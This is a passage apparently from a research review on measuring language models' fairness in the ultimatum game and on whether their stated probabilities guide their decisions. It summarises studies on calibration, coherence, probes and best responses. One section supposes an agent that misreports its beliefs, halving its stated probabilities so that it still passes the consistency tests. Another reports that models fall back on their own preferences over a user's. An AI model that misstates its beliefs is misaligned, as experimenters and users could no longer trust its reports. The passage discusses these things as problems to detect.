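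The same exercise would reveal very little about Gemma-2. It refused essentially every offer up to half under the ordinary rules, so a proposer facing a copy of it can expect almost nothing from any of those offers. If the menu stopped at 50, every offer would have a forgone payoff close to zero.

A menu for language models should therefore include higher offers. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), ChatGPT's most common offer was 60 percent, and as a responder it refused almost every offer of half or less. Its generous offers may not be altruistic, because offering 60 percent earns the most against a copy that refuses an even split but accepts 60 percent. ChatGPT may also have confused its own share with its partner's, so an experimenter should check that the model correctly identifies who gets what before interpreting such an offer.

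The consensus effect, assuming that others think as you do, can mislead a model about a human partner but gives the right answer about a copy of itself, so an accurate forecast of a copy doesn't show that the model can predict anyone else. The experimenter can test this by changing the partner. Qwen3-8B accepts everything and Gemma-2 refuses nearly everything. A proposer that can predict its partner should therefore state very different probabilities for the two, provided it has enough information to tell them apart, while one that only projects its own behaviour will give similar probabilities for both.

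Twenty games per offer can reveal differences this large but are too few to settle close cases. Agent A's best offer changed when the probability it assigned to a $40 offer being accepted fell by about three percentage points. Measuring an acceptance rate of 85 percent with a standard error of 1.5 points takes about 570 games at that offer.

### Answers remembered from the literature

Decades of published ultimatum experiments are available as training text. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tested how models respond to unfair offers, suggests that some of the models' consistency may come from how well the training data covers the game. Barrie and Törnberg argue more generally in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that when models reproduce a famous result, their behaviour alone may not show whether they did so by interacting or by remembering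 the experiment.

Bin Tareaf found a likely example in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that made cooperation the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Defecting only lowered the model's score here, though it makes sense at the end of the ordinary game, and people often do it then.

A model can use a remembered rejection rate as a forecast when choosing an offer, just as a person could after reading that students refuse 20 percent offers about half the time. The problem arises when a model remembers the usual offer and the usual rejection rates separately. Students refuse 20 percent so often that an even split earns more on average. A model that recalled "people offer half" in one conversation and "people often refuse 20 percent" in another would therefore appear to have chosen the better of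 the two offers, even though it never compared them and the match came from the human data.

Asking a model whether it recognises the game is not a sufficient check. Bin Tareaf asked models this outside the games and found that recognition predicted none of their behaviour. Changing the payoffs is more promising, but paying responders 40 points for rejection would not help much with proposers, because it moves the best offer to just above 40 percent, which is close to what people offer without that payment.

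Paying the proposer after a rejection would work better. Suppose agent A receives $40 whenever its partner refuses, and its forecasts stay the same. Its expected payoff is then $58 from offering $30, $57 from offering $40 and $49.80 from offering $50. The best offer falls from $40 to $30, and an even split now gives up $8.20 in expected payoff instead of $2. This would make it much easier to spot a proposer that keeps offering half because it remembers the standard result. The experimenter would have to collect new forecasts under the new rules, because responders may be less willing to give up money when a refusal no longer leaves the proposer with nothing.

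### Who does the model think it is playing?

A prompt that mentions only "another player" leaves open whether the partner is a person, a copy of the model or a different AI system. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) shows how much this can matter in a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects everyone to reason perfectly should pick 0, and one who expects ordinary players should pick a higher number. Kim ran 28 models 50 times against each kind of opponent, and 21 guessed differently depending on the opponent. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models.

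Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness. The ultimatum test needs only the simpler reading that many models expect AI partners to behave more like the selfish players of economic theory. If they carry that expectation into the ultimatum game, they should predict that an AI will accept very low offers. That prediction would be right for Qwen3-8B but badly wrong for Gemma-2.

Telling a model who its partner is can also change what it does, and the effect depends on the rest of the prompt. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models contribute up to 10 points a round to a shared pool. They told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less to a supposed copy of itself when both players were told to favour the common good, and about 3 points more when both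 were told to be selfish. These differences shrank to about 0.5 and 0.1 points after Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and stopped asking for reasons.

Even if the offer and forecast prompts describe the partner in the same vague way, a model may interpret the description differently each time. Suppose it has agent A's forecasts for human partners and agent B's for AI partners. If it offers $50 on the assumption that its partner is human, then gives probabilities for an AI partner, its forgone payoff will appear to be $14.50, although it was only $2 by its forecasts for human partners. An experimenter can avoid this by running separate tests with a human, a copy of the model and a named model of another kind, and stating the partner's identity in every prompt.

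If the partner is human, the prompt should also say whether the partner knows that an AI is making the offer. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible split of $10. They considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person. A model that bases its forecasts on experiments between humans may therefore underestimate the risk of rejection when its partner knows it is an AI.

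## Do a language model's stated probabilities match its decisions?

A language model can state an acceptance probability for every offer on a menu and then choose its offer for reasons unrelated to those probabilities. An experimenter needs evidence that the probabilities and the choice are related before using the probabilities to judge the offer.

### Accuracy, coherence and use in decisions

Suppose a model says that a partner has an 80 percent chance of accepting $20. The forecast is accurate if partners like this one accept $20 about 80 percent of the time. It is coherent if it and the model's other forecasts together obey the rules of probability, so the model should also give a 20 percent chance of refusal. It describes the basis for the model's decision if the offer depends on that 80 percent estimate, rather than on a different estimate or none at all.

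*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) treats accuracy, coherence and use as separate standards for attributing beliefs to a language model. A forecast can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone.

The fairness test needs forecasts that reflect the beliefs behind the offer, but those forecasts don't have to be accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, every model tested overestimated how likely it was to complete a task, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. A proposer with a similar bias about its partners could still make the best offer by its own estimates.

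Coherence is of limited importance here because the rules of probability hardly restrict a set of acceptance forecasts. The main rule is that the chances of acceptance and refusal for the same offer must add up to one. The forecasts for different offers can take almost any values, since a responder might accept $40 and refuse $50.

### Two conditions that assume nothing about values

A model that forgoes a large payoff may value something besides money, or it may not be acting on the forecasts it states. Yamin and colleagues devised a test of the second possibility that does not require knowing what the model values. The experimenter collects many cases with known outcomes and, without revealing those outcomes, asks the model for a probability in one context and a decision in another. If the model acts on the probabilities it states, the data should meet two conditions.

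If a model's stated probabilities contain everything it knows about the outcome, then among cases with the same stated probability, its decisions should provide no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60 percent chance of being ill, and 60 of them are. It diagnoses 50 as ill and 50 as healthy. Each group should include about 30 ill patients. If 40 of those it diagnosed as ill are ill, but 20 of the others are too, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out.

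The second condition is that choices shift in only one direction as the stated probability rises. Suppose a model diagnoses illness in 10 percent of the patients it gives a 20 percent chance of being ill, 60 percent of those it gives a 50 percent chance, and 30 percent of those it gives an 80 percent chance. No consistent preference explains this pattern. A model that prefers to diagnose ill people should not diagnose illness less often as the chance rises from 50 to 80 percent, and one that prefers to diagnose healthy people should not diagnose it more often as the chance rises from 20 to 50 percent.

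With more than two options, each option gets a score for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average score of the model's choices must rise with its stated probability of illness. A computer searches for scores that meet this condition, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose them. The condition fails only if no scores meet it.

Both conditions hold for cautious and bold decision-makers alike, so neither depends on the model's values. One doctor may diagnose an illness when its chance is 30 percent and another only when it is 70 percent, but each will be equally willing to diagnose two patients who seem equally likely to be ill, and more willing as the chance rises. The conditions also allow for random mistakes, including those described by the logit rule. Yamin and colleagues show that the first condition also holds for a common type of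 risk aversion, so such risk aversion can't explain a failure of that condition.

The one assumption is that the agent's values depend only on its action and the outcome, not on other details of the case. Without it, any behaviour would be consistent with any belief. The assumption might not hold in an ultimatum game. Suppose a proposer prefers to be generous to poor partners, and poor partners also accept low offers more often. Its offers would then carry information about who will accept, and the first condition could fail even though the proposer reported its beliefs honestly.

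A model has to meet both conditions because the first is easy to satisfy alone. If a model states random probabilities and decides by flipping a coin, its decisions carry no information about the outcome, so it meets the first condition even though its probabilities don't guide its decisions.

### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, or a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real patient data, and the fever and colic tasks used probability models built by an expert in pediatric medicine. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. In each case, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

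The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the true outcome from the stated probability, then measured how much its error fell when they added the model's decision as an input.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error | Tasks with a clear fall | Tasks where choices rose strictly with the stated probability |
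|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The stated probabilities of the three stronger models therefore left out little on average, but the amount varied by task. For heart disease, the error fell by 10 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 22 percent for DeepSeek-R1. An experimenter can't assume that a model's forecasts will work as well in one setting as they did in another.

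The second condition held strictly in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were consistent with choices that never moved in the wrong direction but sometimes stayed the same. Llama clearly violated the condition on the fever task.

Even after Yamin and colleagues rescaled the stated probabilities to match the actual rates of illness, the first condition still failed in every combination. They also tested coherence by asking the models for the chance of illness with and without an extra fact about the patient. A model's overall forecast should equal the average of its forecasts for each possible value of that fact, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical baseline did. Those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

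### Why a model can pass and still misreport

When an event either happens or doesn't, both conditions depend only on how the stated probabilities group and rank the cases, not on the size of the numbers. An agent that reported half of each probability it privately estimated would pass as easily as an honest one. If it acted whenever its private estimate was at least 60 percent, it would look like an honest agent that acts at 30 percent or more.

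This distortion could reverse the result of the fairness test. If agent B had halved its stated probabilities for every offer below $50, the $20 offer would have appeared worth $32 instead of $64, and the even split would have looked like the best offer. The same reversal could happen without deceit if a model ranked partners correctly but stated probabilities that were consistently too low.

The conditions are also uninformative about a model that always makes the same decision, such as offering half to every partner. Its offers carry no information about who would accept less, and they never shift in the wrong direction. This is the kind of model whose motive an experimenter would most like to know. The experimenter could vary the partners until the model's offer changes, or ask it to make other decisions about the same partner, such as whether to bet that the partner would accept $20.

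### One hidden number behind 16 answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied nine models using several decisions about each case. They collected answers to 16 prompts on each of 500 cases in three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the social deduction game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

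Three of the prompts asked how likely the event was, in different formats. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 specified when the model should act. For example, a prompt might tell the model to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 percent. Another might offer a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise, and a third might say that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm. A decision-maker who cares only about the expected result should use a 20 percent threshold in all three.

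Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. They required that a higher number make the model state a higher probability and act more readily. They fitted these relationships on one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. In one version they predicted the 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and in another they did the reverse.

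The predictions worked well for the most capable models. They correctly ranked two cases where the model's answers differed 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference, so the capable models' answers didn't seem to require a more complicated explanation.

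For the best models, the probability stated in response to one simple question had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. An experimenter who can ask only for a probability therefore loses little predictive power, at least in domains like these. In weaker models, the stated probability was a poorer measure of the hidden number, which also predicted their decisions less well.

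Smolin and Wilder also used the prompts with instructed thresholds to test whether the stated probabilities were the right size. They estimated the stated probability at which each model switched from not acting to acting. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to switching at the instructed threshold. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B often switched at other probabilities, and their switching points depended on the prompt's wording. For example, models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice without one.

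This comparison can detect a distortion that Yamin and colleagues' conditions miss. If an agent reported half of each private estimate but otherwise followed instructions, it would act at a stated probability of 10 percent when told to act at 20 percent. An agent could still escape detection by making its decisions fit its false reports.

The results are less conclusive about ultimatum offers, because the prompts for 12 of the 13 decisions specified what probability or payoffs to use. They show that a capable model can apply its stated probabilities when it is given instructions for doing so. A proposer gets no such instructions and may offer half without considering any probability.

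### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different reasoning and lead to different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

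They also collected all 16 answers after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. A model's answers usually predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted one another to some extent, so part of the model's beliefs stayed the same across the pieces of reasoning.

A model's preferred action can also change within a single answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) tracked which of four moves a model favoured as it reasoned, and reported that the favourite changed six times on average before the model settled on one.

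An offer and a forecast from separate contexts may rest on different reasoning about the partner. To prevent this, the experimenter can first have the model reason about the partner without naming an offer or a probability. The experimenter then copies that reasoning into two contexts and asks for the offer in one and the forecasts in the other. The offer and forecasts are then based on the same reasoning, and neither answer can influence the other.

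But thinking about the partner first may make the offer more strategic, as asking people for forecasts seems to have done in Croson's experiment. The experimenter should also collect offers without the shared reasoning and check whether they differ.

### Bets and answers that contradict stated beliefs

Some earlier results were much less encouraging. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the chances of future events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them the market's odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 70 percent chance should bet on it if the market's odds imply 60 percent, and against it if they imply 80 percent. No model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs in a majority of cases.

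Lack of betting skill probably doesn't explain why the models' bets didn't match their stated beliefs, because most of the models bet correctly in simple cases such as a fair coin toss. The bets weren't random either, because each model mostly chose the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed the goal it was supposed to maximise.

Some of the mismatch may arise because the betting prompt included the market's odds and the belief prompt did not. A sensible forecaster who saw that the market's estimate differed from their own might move towards it and bet less, though this alone shouldn't make them bet on the opposite side. The betting prompt also described the market as fair. If a model took this to mean that the odds were correct, neither bet would have an expected profit.

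Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers they changed. A consistent model should keep the answers it is more confident in. They scored consistency from −1 (completely inconsistent) to +1 (perfectly consistent) for three measures of confidence. Confidence stated in words was off by about 13 percentage points on average and scored 0.36. Confidence calculated from the probabilities a model gave to its possible next words was off by about 43 points but scored 0.47. The less accurate measure matched the models' behavior better, so an experimenter shouldn't choose a way of eliciting beliefs by its accuracy alone.

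The models in that study were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and older or smaller systems. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in somewhat newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A model earned one point for a correct answer, lost a stated number of points for a wrong one and scored zero if it declined to answer. It should answer only if it is at least 91 percent confident when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99 percent confident when the penalty is 100.

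The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty. On a set of very difficult questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67 percent, and only 26 percent of its decisions to answer or decline were the best choice given its stated confidence. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct rule to that stated confidence, the model's average loss fell by more than 80 percent, so its probabilities were useful even though it had not used them. Telling models to base their decisions on their confidence made almost no difference.

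This pattern would be easy to misread in a fairness test. A model that answers every question despite a large penalty may be following a habit from training rather than valuing answering for its own sake. Likewise, a model that always offers half may be doing so out of habit rather than because it values fairness. Alternatively, models may understand the payoffs in a prompt but act on their own preferences. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes further work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of those a user specified. That would be less of a problem for the fairness test, which is meant to reveal the model's own preferences, but the experimenter would still have to distinguish a preference from a habit.

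GPT-5.6 Terra used instructed thresholds better, which suggests that stronger models have improved. The comparison isn't exact, because Smolin and Wilder's thresholds ranged from 5 to 33 percent, while Wang and colleagues' largest penalties required more than 90 percent confidence.

### Forecasts that don't add up

Even capable models can state probabilities that contradict one another. Suppose a model gives an 85 percent chance that its partner will accept $40 and a 25 percent chance that the partner will refuse. Someone could sell the model a $1 bet on each outcome for 85 and 25 cents, collect $1.10, and pay out $1 whether the partner accepted or refused. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and one exists only if the probabilities are incoherent.

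*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured incoherence in 15 models by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked that a bettor could make against each model's stated probabilities. The models were asked for the chances that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate context. One model gave 40 percent to one range, 38.33 percent to the next and 81.67 percent to the two together, though the separate figures add up to 78.33 percent.

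The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Newer models were not always more coherent. No model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

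GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when its prompt contained irrelevant remarks. Mentioning that a phone battery was at 70 percent made a significant difference, and some other remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Asking for the same forecast repeatedly would not have revealed the problem, because 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events in a single context nearly eliminated the incoherence.

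It may therefore be better to ask a proposer for all its acceptance probabilities at once, in a prompt with no unnecessary numbers. But even probabilities that are consistent with each other may not describe what drives an offer. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence is a property of a model's answers, which may not match its true beliefs, and that a forecaster who is certain of something absurd can be perfectly coherent.

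Incoherent stated probabilities can also help explain decisions. In Bellemare and colleagues' experiment, the two question wordings left 22 out of 100 responders unaccounted for at an offer of 300 points. By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, that is a guaranteed profit of 11 cents per dollar, well within the range for language models. The stated beliefs still helped explain the proposers' offers.

### What a stronger model's forecasts can settle

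Smolin and Wilder found that a strong model's stated probabilities predict many of its other answers, which gives an experimenter good reason to take them seriously. But their results don't show that the probabilities are precise enough to settle close cases. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, repeated forecasts from GPT-5 with high reasoning had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. If forecasts about partners varied as much, averaging 25 of them would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points. Agent A's result depends on a difference of about three points, so even a small systematic error could reverse it.

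Agent B's result is much more secure, because it would be wrong only if four of the agent's forecasts were too high, three of them by at least 12 points. A strong model could still have made errors that large if it used the probability scale differently when forecasting than when choosing.

An experimenter can check for this by giving B a threshold. In a new context, the prompt would describe the same partner and tell B to offer $20 if the chance of acceptance is at least 65 percent, and $50 otherwise. Since B stated an 80 percent chance, it should offer $20. If it does, the belief it acted on was high enough for a $20 offer to earn more than an even split, and B's usual offer of $50 needs some explanation other than fear of rejection. If it offers $50, the experimenter can't rely on the 80 percent figure to show that B was giving up money.

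## Do language models best-respond to their beliefs about opponents?

A model can forecast its partner's behaviour well and still choose badly. If a proposer with agent B's forecasts picked each of the six offers equally often, it would forgo $11.08 on average, not much less than the $14.50 that B forgoes by always offering $50. A large forgone payoff is therefore evidence of generosity only if the agent usually finds its best choice when fairness is not a consideration. Several studies have measured how often language models find their best choice in other games.

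### Beliefs read from inside the model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs both in models' answers and in their internal states. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal workings anyone can download and inspect, in three kinds of game:

- **Matrix games.** The model saw up to 30 past rounds and chose between two actions, with random payoffs from 0 to 10. The opponent played each action with a fixed probability that the model had to infer.
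- **A version of Kuhn poker.** Three players each held one card from a deck of 20 and bet over three rounds. The model had to infer the other players' cards from their bets.
- **The Chameleon.** Each player gives a one-word clue to a secret word, but one player doesn't know the word and tries to hide this. The others try to work out who it is.

Before a language model answers a prompt, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, called its internal state. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the state just before the model chose an action, then adjusted the weights until the formula's output matched the truth about the opponent as closely as possible. They call this output the model's internal belief and checked its accuracy on games they had not used to set the weights. They also asked the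 model to state its belief in words, given the same game history.

Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the Chameleon's secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method than a fitted probe. The comparison favours the probes, because fitting them to games with known answers corrects any consistent error in how the internal state relates to the truth, and the stated beliefs were not corrected in this way.

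Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what each model would have earned in 1,000 matrix games by best-responding to its own internal belief. This would have raised its expected payoff in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 70B would have achieved 96.2 percent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. Best-responding to their stated beliefs would also have earned the models more than they actually earned.

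The 95 percent figure makes the models look worse than they were. It compares the best response with the probabilities a model gave to both actions, so even a model that put 99 percent on the better action would count as earning less than it could. A more informative figure is that Llama closed 34.4 percent of the gap between random and optimal play. If the stakes were equal in every game, a player would achieve this by choosing the better action about 67 percent of the time.

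Part of the shortfall came from a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90 percent when it was labelled A, but a much lower and more variable probability when it was labelled B. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. An experimenter who labelled the even split "A" could mistake this preference for fairness, so the labels on offers should change from run to run, though this would not remove a preference for the number 50 itself.

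### Is the probe's reading the model's belief?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by pushing the model's internal state in the direction the probe associates with a different opponent. In around 70 percent of matrix-game trials, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make against such an opponent, compared with 50 percent by chance. This weak effect could mean that the model makes poor use of its belief, or that the probe found something other than the belief behind the choice.

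Sobotka and colleagues reply that their main result doesn't depend on which explanation is right. When the model chose, the information was present in a form that the next stage of processing could read directly, because each stage also begins by taking weighted sums. The model only had to compare two expected payoffs to choose well. They add that the gap also appears with stated beliefs, which involve no probe.

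This is a good reply to the objection that the models lacked the information to play better. But the probe is unsuitable for the fairness test, which needs the belief behind the offer even when that belief is wrong. Suppose a proposer's internal state consistently represents a 50 percent chance of acceptance when the true chance is 80 percent. A probe fitted to the true rates would learn to map this state to 80 percent. The proposer's cautious offer would then look generous, when in fact the proposer made it because it underestimated the chance of acceptance.

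The probe may also have done some of the inference itself. Sobotka and colleagues applied a linear formula to the game history, without using the model. The formula predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, since the strategy is close to how often the opponent has played each action. It did no better than chance at harder tasks where the probe still succeeded, such as working out the game's equilibrium. The evidence that the model formed a belief is therefore weakest for the opponent's strategy, which is the quantity used in the payoff calculation.

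An experimenter could instead fit a probe to the model's stated forecasts. In the matrix games, the model's internal state when it chose predicted its later forecasts of its opponent better than it predicted the truth. Much of the information behind a stated belief is therefore already present when the model acts, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Stated beliefs in five games

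In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) compared language models' actions with their stated beliefs at every decision in five two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The games were two small versions of poker, the bidding game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's moves. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played 1,000 hands against each of four opponents, and the researchers repeated this ten times with different deals.

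After each action, the researchers separately asked the model for its probabilities about what the opponent was hiding, such as a card or a die. This request included the same information about the game but left out the action the model had just chosen. The researchers then worked out which actions were best responses to the stated belief, assuming both players would follow an equilibrium strategy for the rest of the hand.

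| Model | Probability on a best response | By chance | Share of the gap between chance and full consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.8% | 37.6% | 24% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 43.1% | 37.5% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 39.0% | 36.1% | 5% |

The chance level is the share of legal actions that are best responses, and it varies widely between games. In Liar's Dice, Qwen best-responded 44 percent of the time, compared with a chance level of 14 percent. OLMo best-responded more often in Kuhn poker, 52 percent of the time, but this was only two points above chance.

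Near-ties don't explain these low rates. When Kingston and colleagues counted every action within 0.01 payoff units of the best as a best response, the rates and the chance levels both rose, and the gaps between them changed little. The models also didn't seem to be acting on better beliefs than they stated. Their actions were best responses to the correct probabilities against an equilibrium opponent about as often as they were best responses to their stated probabilities.

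The wording of the prompts might explain some of the mismatch. The belief prompt told the model to assume that its opponent could not be exploited, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent. The model's two answers could therefore have been about different opponents. Kingston and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with matching descriptions of the opponent in both prompts.

### When to withhold a score

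Some of the models' decisions could not show whether they were acting on their beliefs. Kingston and colleagues withhold a belief score, and give the reason, in three situations:

- They can't calculate the score reliably, for example because there are fewer than 30 usable decisions.
- The model never faced two different situations with the same legal actions, so its choices had no chance to vary.
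- The situation changed enough to change the correct belief, but the model chose the same action and stated the same belief every time.

They withheld 57 of 180 scores under this rule, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex. Those games involve no chance, so a model that always gives its most likely answer may face almost the same situation repeatedly.

The rule still includes a model that always acts the same way but states different beliefs, so Kingston and colleagues also report results for the games and opponents where the model's action changed with the situation in more than half of its decisions. In these cases, Qwen exceeded chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell four points below it. A fairness test on OLMo would be hard to interpret, because even when its actions varied, they had no useful relation to its stated beliefs.

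In the ultimatum game, a fair-minded proposer might offer half to everyone, so a constant offer alone is not enough reason to withhold a result. The experimenter should also check whether the proposer's forecasts differ between very lenient and very tough partners. If they don't, the proposer's forgone payoff means little.

A low temperature can also make a model look more consistent than it is. At temperature zero, the model chose the same action every time in 16 of the 46 combinations of model, game and opponent where its action could have varied. At 0.2, it did so in only five of 50, although the best-response rates stayed about the same. A proposer that always offers $50 at temperature zero may prefer that offer only slightly to $20, so the test should use a higher temperature.

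### Models that reason before choosing

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found much closer agreement between beliefs and actions in four more recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Level-k theory classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below.

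The study used four games in which almost every level has its own best action. In one game, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly two points less than the other gets 24 extra. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68 and a level-2 player for 66, so a player's request shows its level.

Zhang and Sarkar told each model its opponent's level, from 0 to 9. A separate model then read the player's reasoning and extracted the move the player expected from its opponent. They converted both the expected move and the chosen action into levels and found that the average levels were nearly identical throughout the range. They describe this as an upper estimate of consistency, because they dropped trials in which either level was unclear, and those trials were more likely to involve confused reasoning.

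Consistent models were not always correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right action in 41 to 54 percent of trials, depending on the game, compared with 71 to 93 percent for the others. It was still within one level of the right answer at least 91 percent of the time. It tended to stop one step early, but the steps it wrote down were mostly correct best responses. A proposer like this would make the best offer given a mistaken belief about its partner, so its forgone payoff would be zero.

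In another version, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. At the deepest level tested, their requests were often not best responses to their beliefs. In the game just described, the models correctly expected a request of 52, to which the best response is 50, but they asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

The models' choice to ask for 70 was more sensible than it looks. Zhang and Sarkar added random variation to the opponent's moves, and by their formula this opponent asks for 52 only about 76 percent of the time. Asking for 50 therefore earns 68.3 points on average, while asking for 70 earns exactly 70. Against an opponent one level lower, the same calculation favours the deeper answer, and the models' actions did match their beliefs in that case.

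The same scoring problem affects the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim part of 20 points. Both players receive their claims in full if the total is at most 20. Otherwise, the player with the smaller claim receives 80 percent of it and the other receives nothing. When the models had to infer the opponent's level, they gave the answer scored as correct in less than 3 percent of trials. But against a level-1 opponent with this much random variation, that answer, a claim of 18, yields about 5.9 points on average, while a claim of 15 yields about 10.5. Knowing only which claim a player thinks its opponent is most likely to make is therefore not enough to identify the player's best response. The ultimatum test avoids this error by having models estimate the chance of acceptance at every offer.

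### Good choices without correct beliefs

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) followed a model's beliefs and choices while it was reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. In each round, both players got three points if they both cooperated and one point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got five points and the cooperator got none.

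The researchers stopped the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about what it would do. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The belief usually settled before the choice. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the belief reached its final value a median of 40 percent of the way through the reasoning, while the choice generally settled only at the end. Against every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in choice better than changes in choice predicted later changes in belief.

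| Opponent | Correctly identified after reasoning | Probability of the best action before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Copies the model's last move | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model rarely recognised the random opponent but usually played the best action against it. Defecting is best against several of these opponents, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model tended to defect when it was unsure. Similarly, a proposer could offer half out of habit, and that offer could happen to be the best response to its forecasts.

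Reasoning made the model play worse against the opponent that copied its last move. After several rounds of mutual defection, the model increasingly mistook this opponent for one that always defects, and defecting is the best response to that belief. The table scores actions against the true opponent, so defecting counts as a failure even when it followed from the model's belief. Such a defection would not count as a failure if the forgone payoff were calculated from the model's own forecasts.

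### What carries over to stronger models

The low best-response rates come mostly from small or older models that answered without reasoning first. In their main experiments, Sobotka and colleagues asked models to reply with only a single letter. Kingston and colleagues tested no reasoning models and say their results don't describe language models in general.

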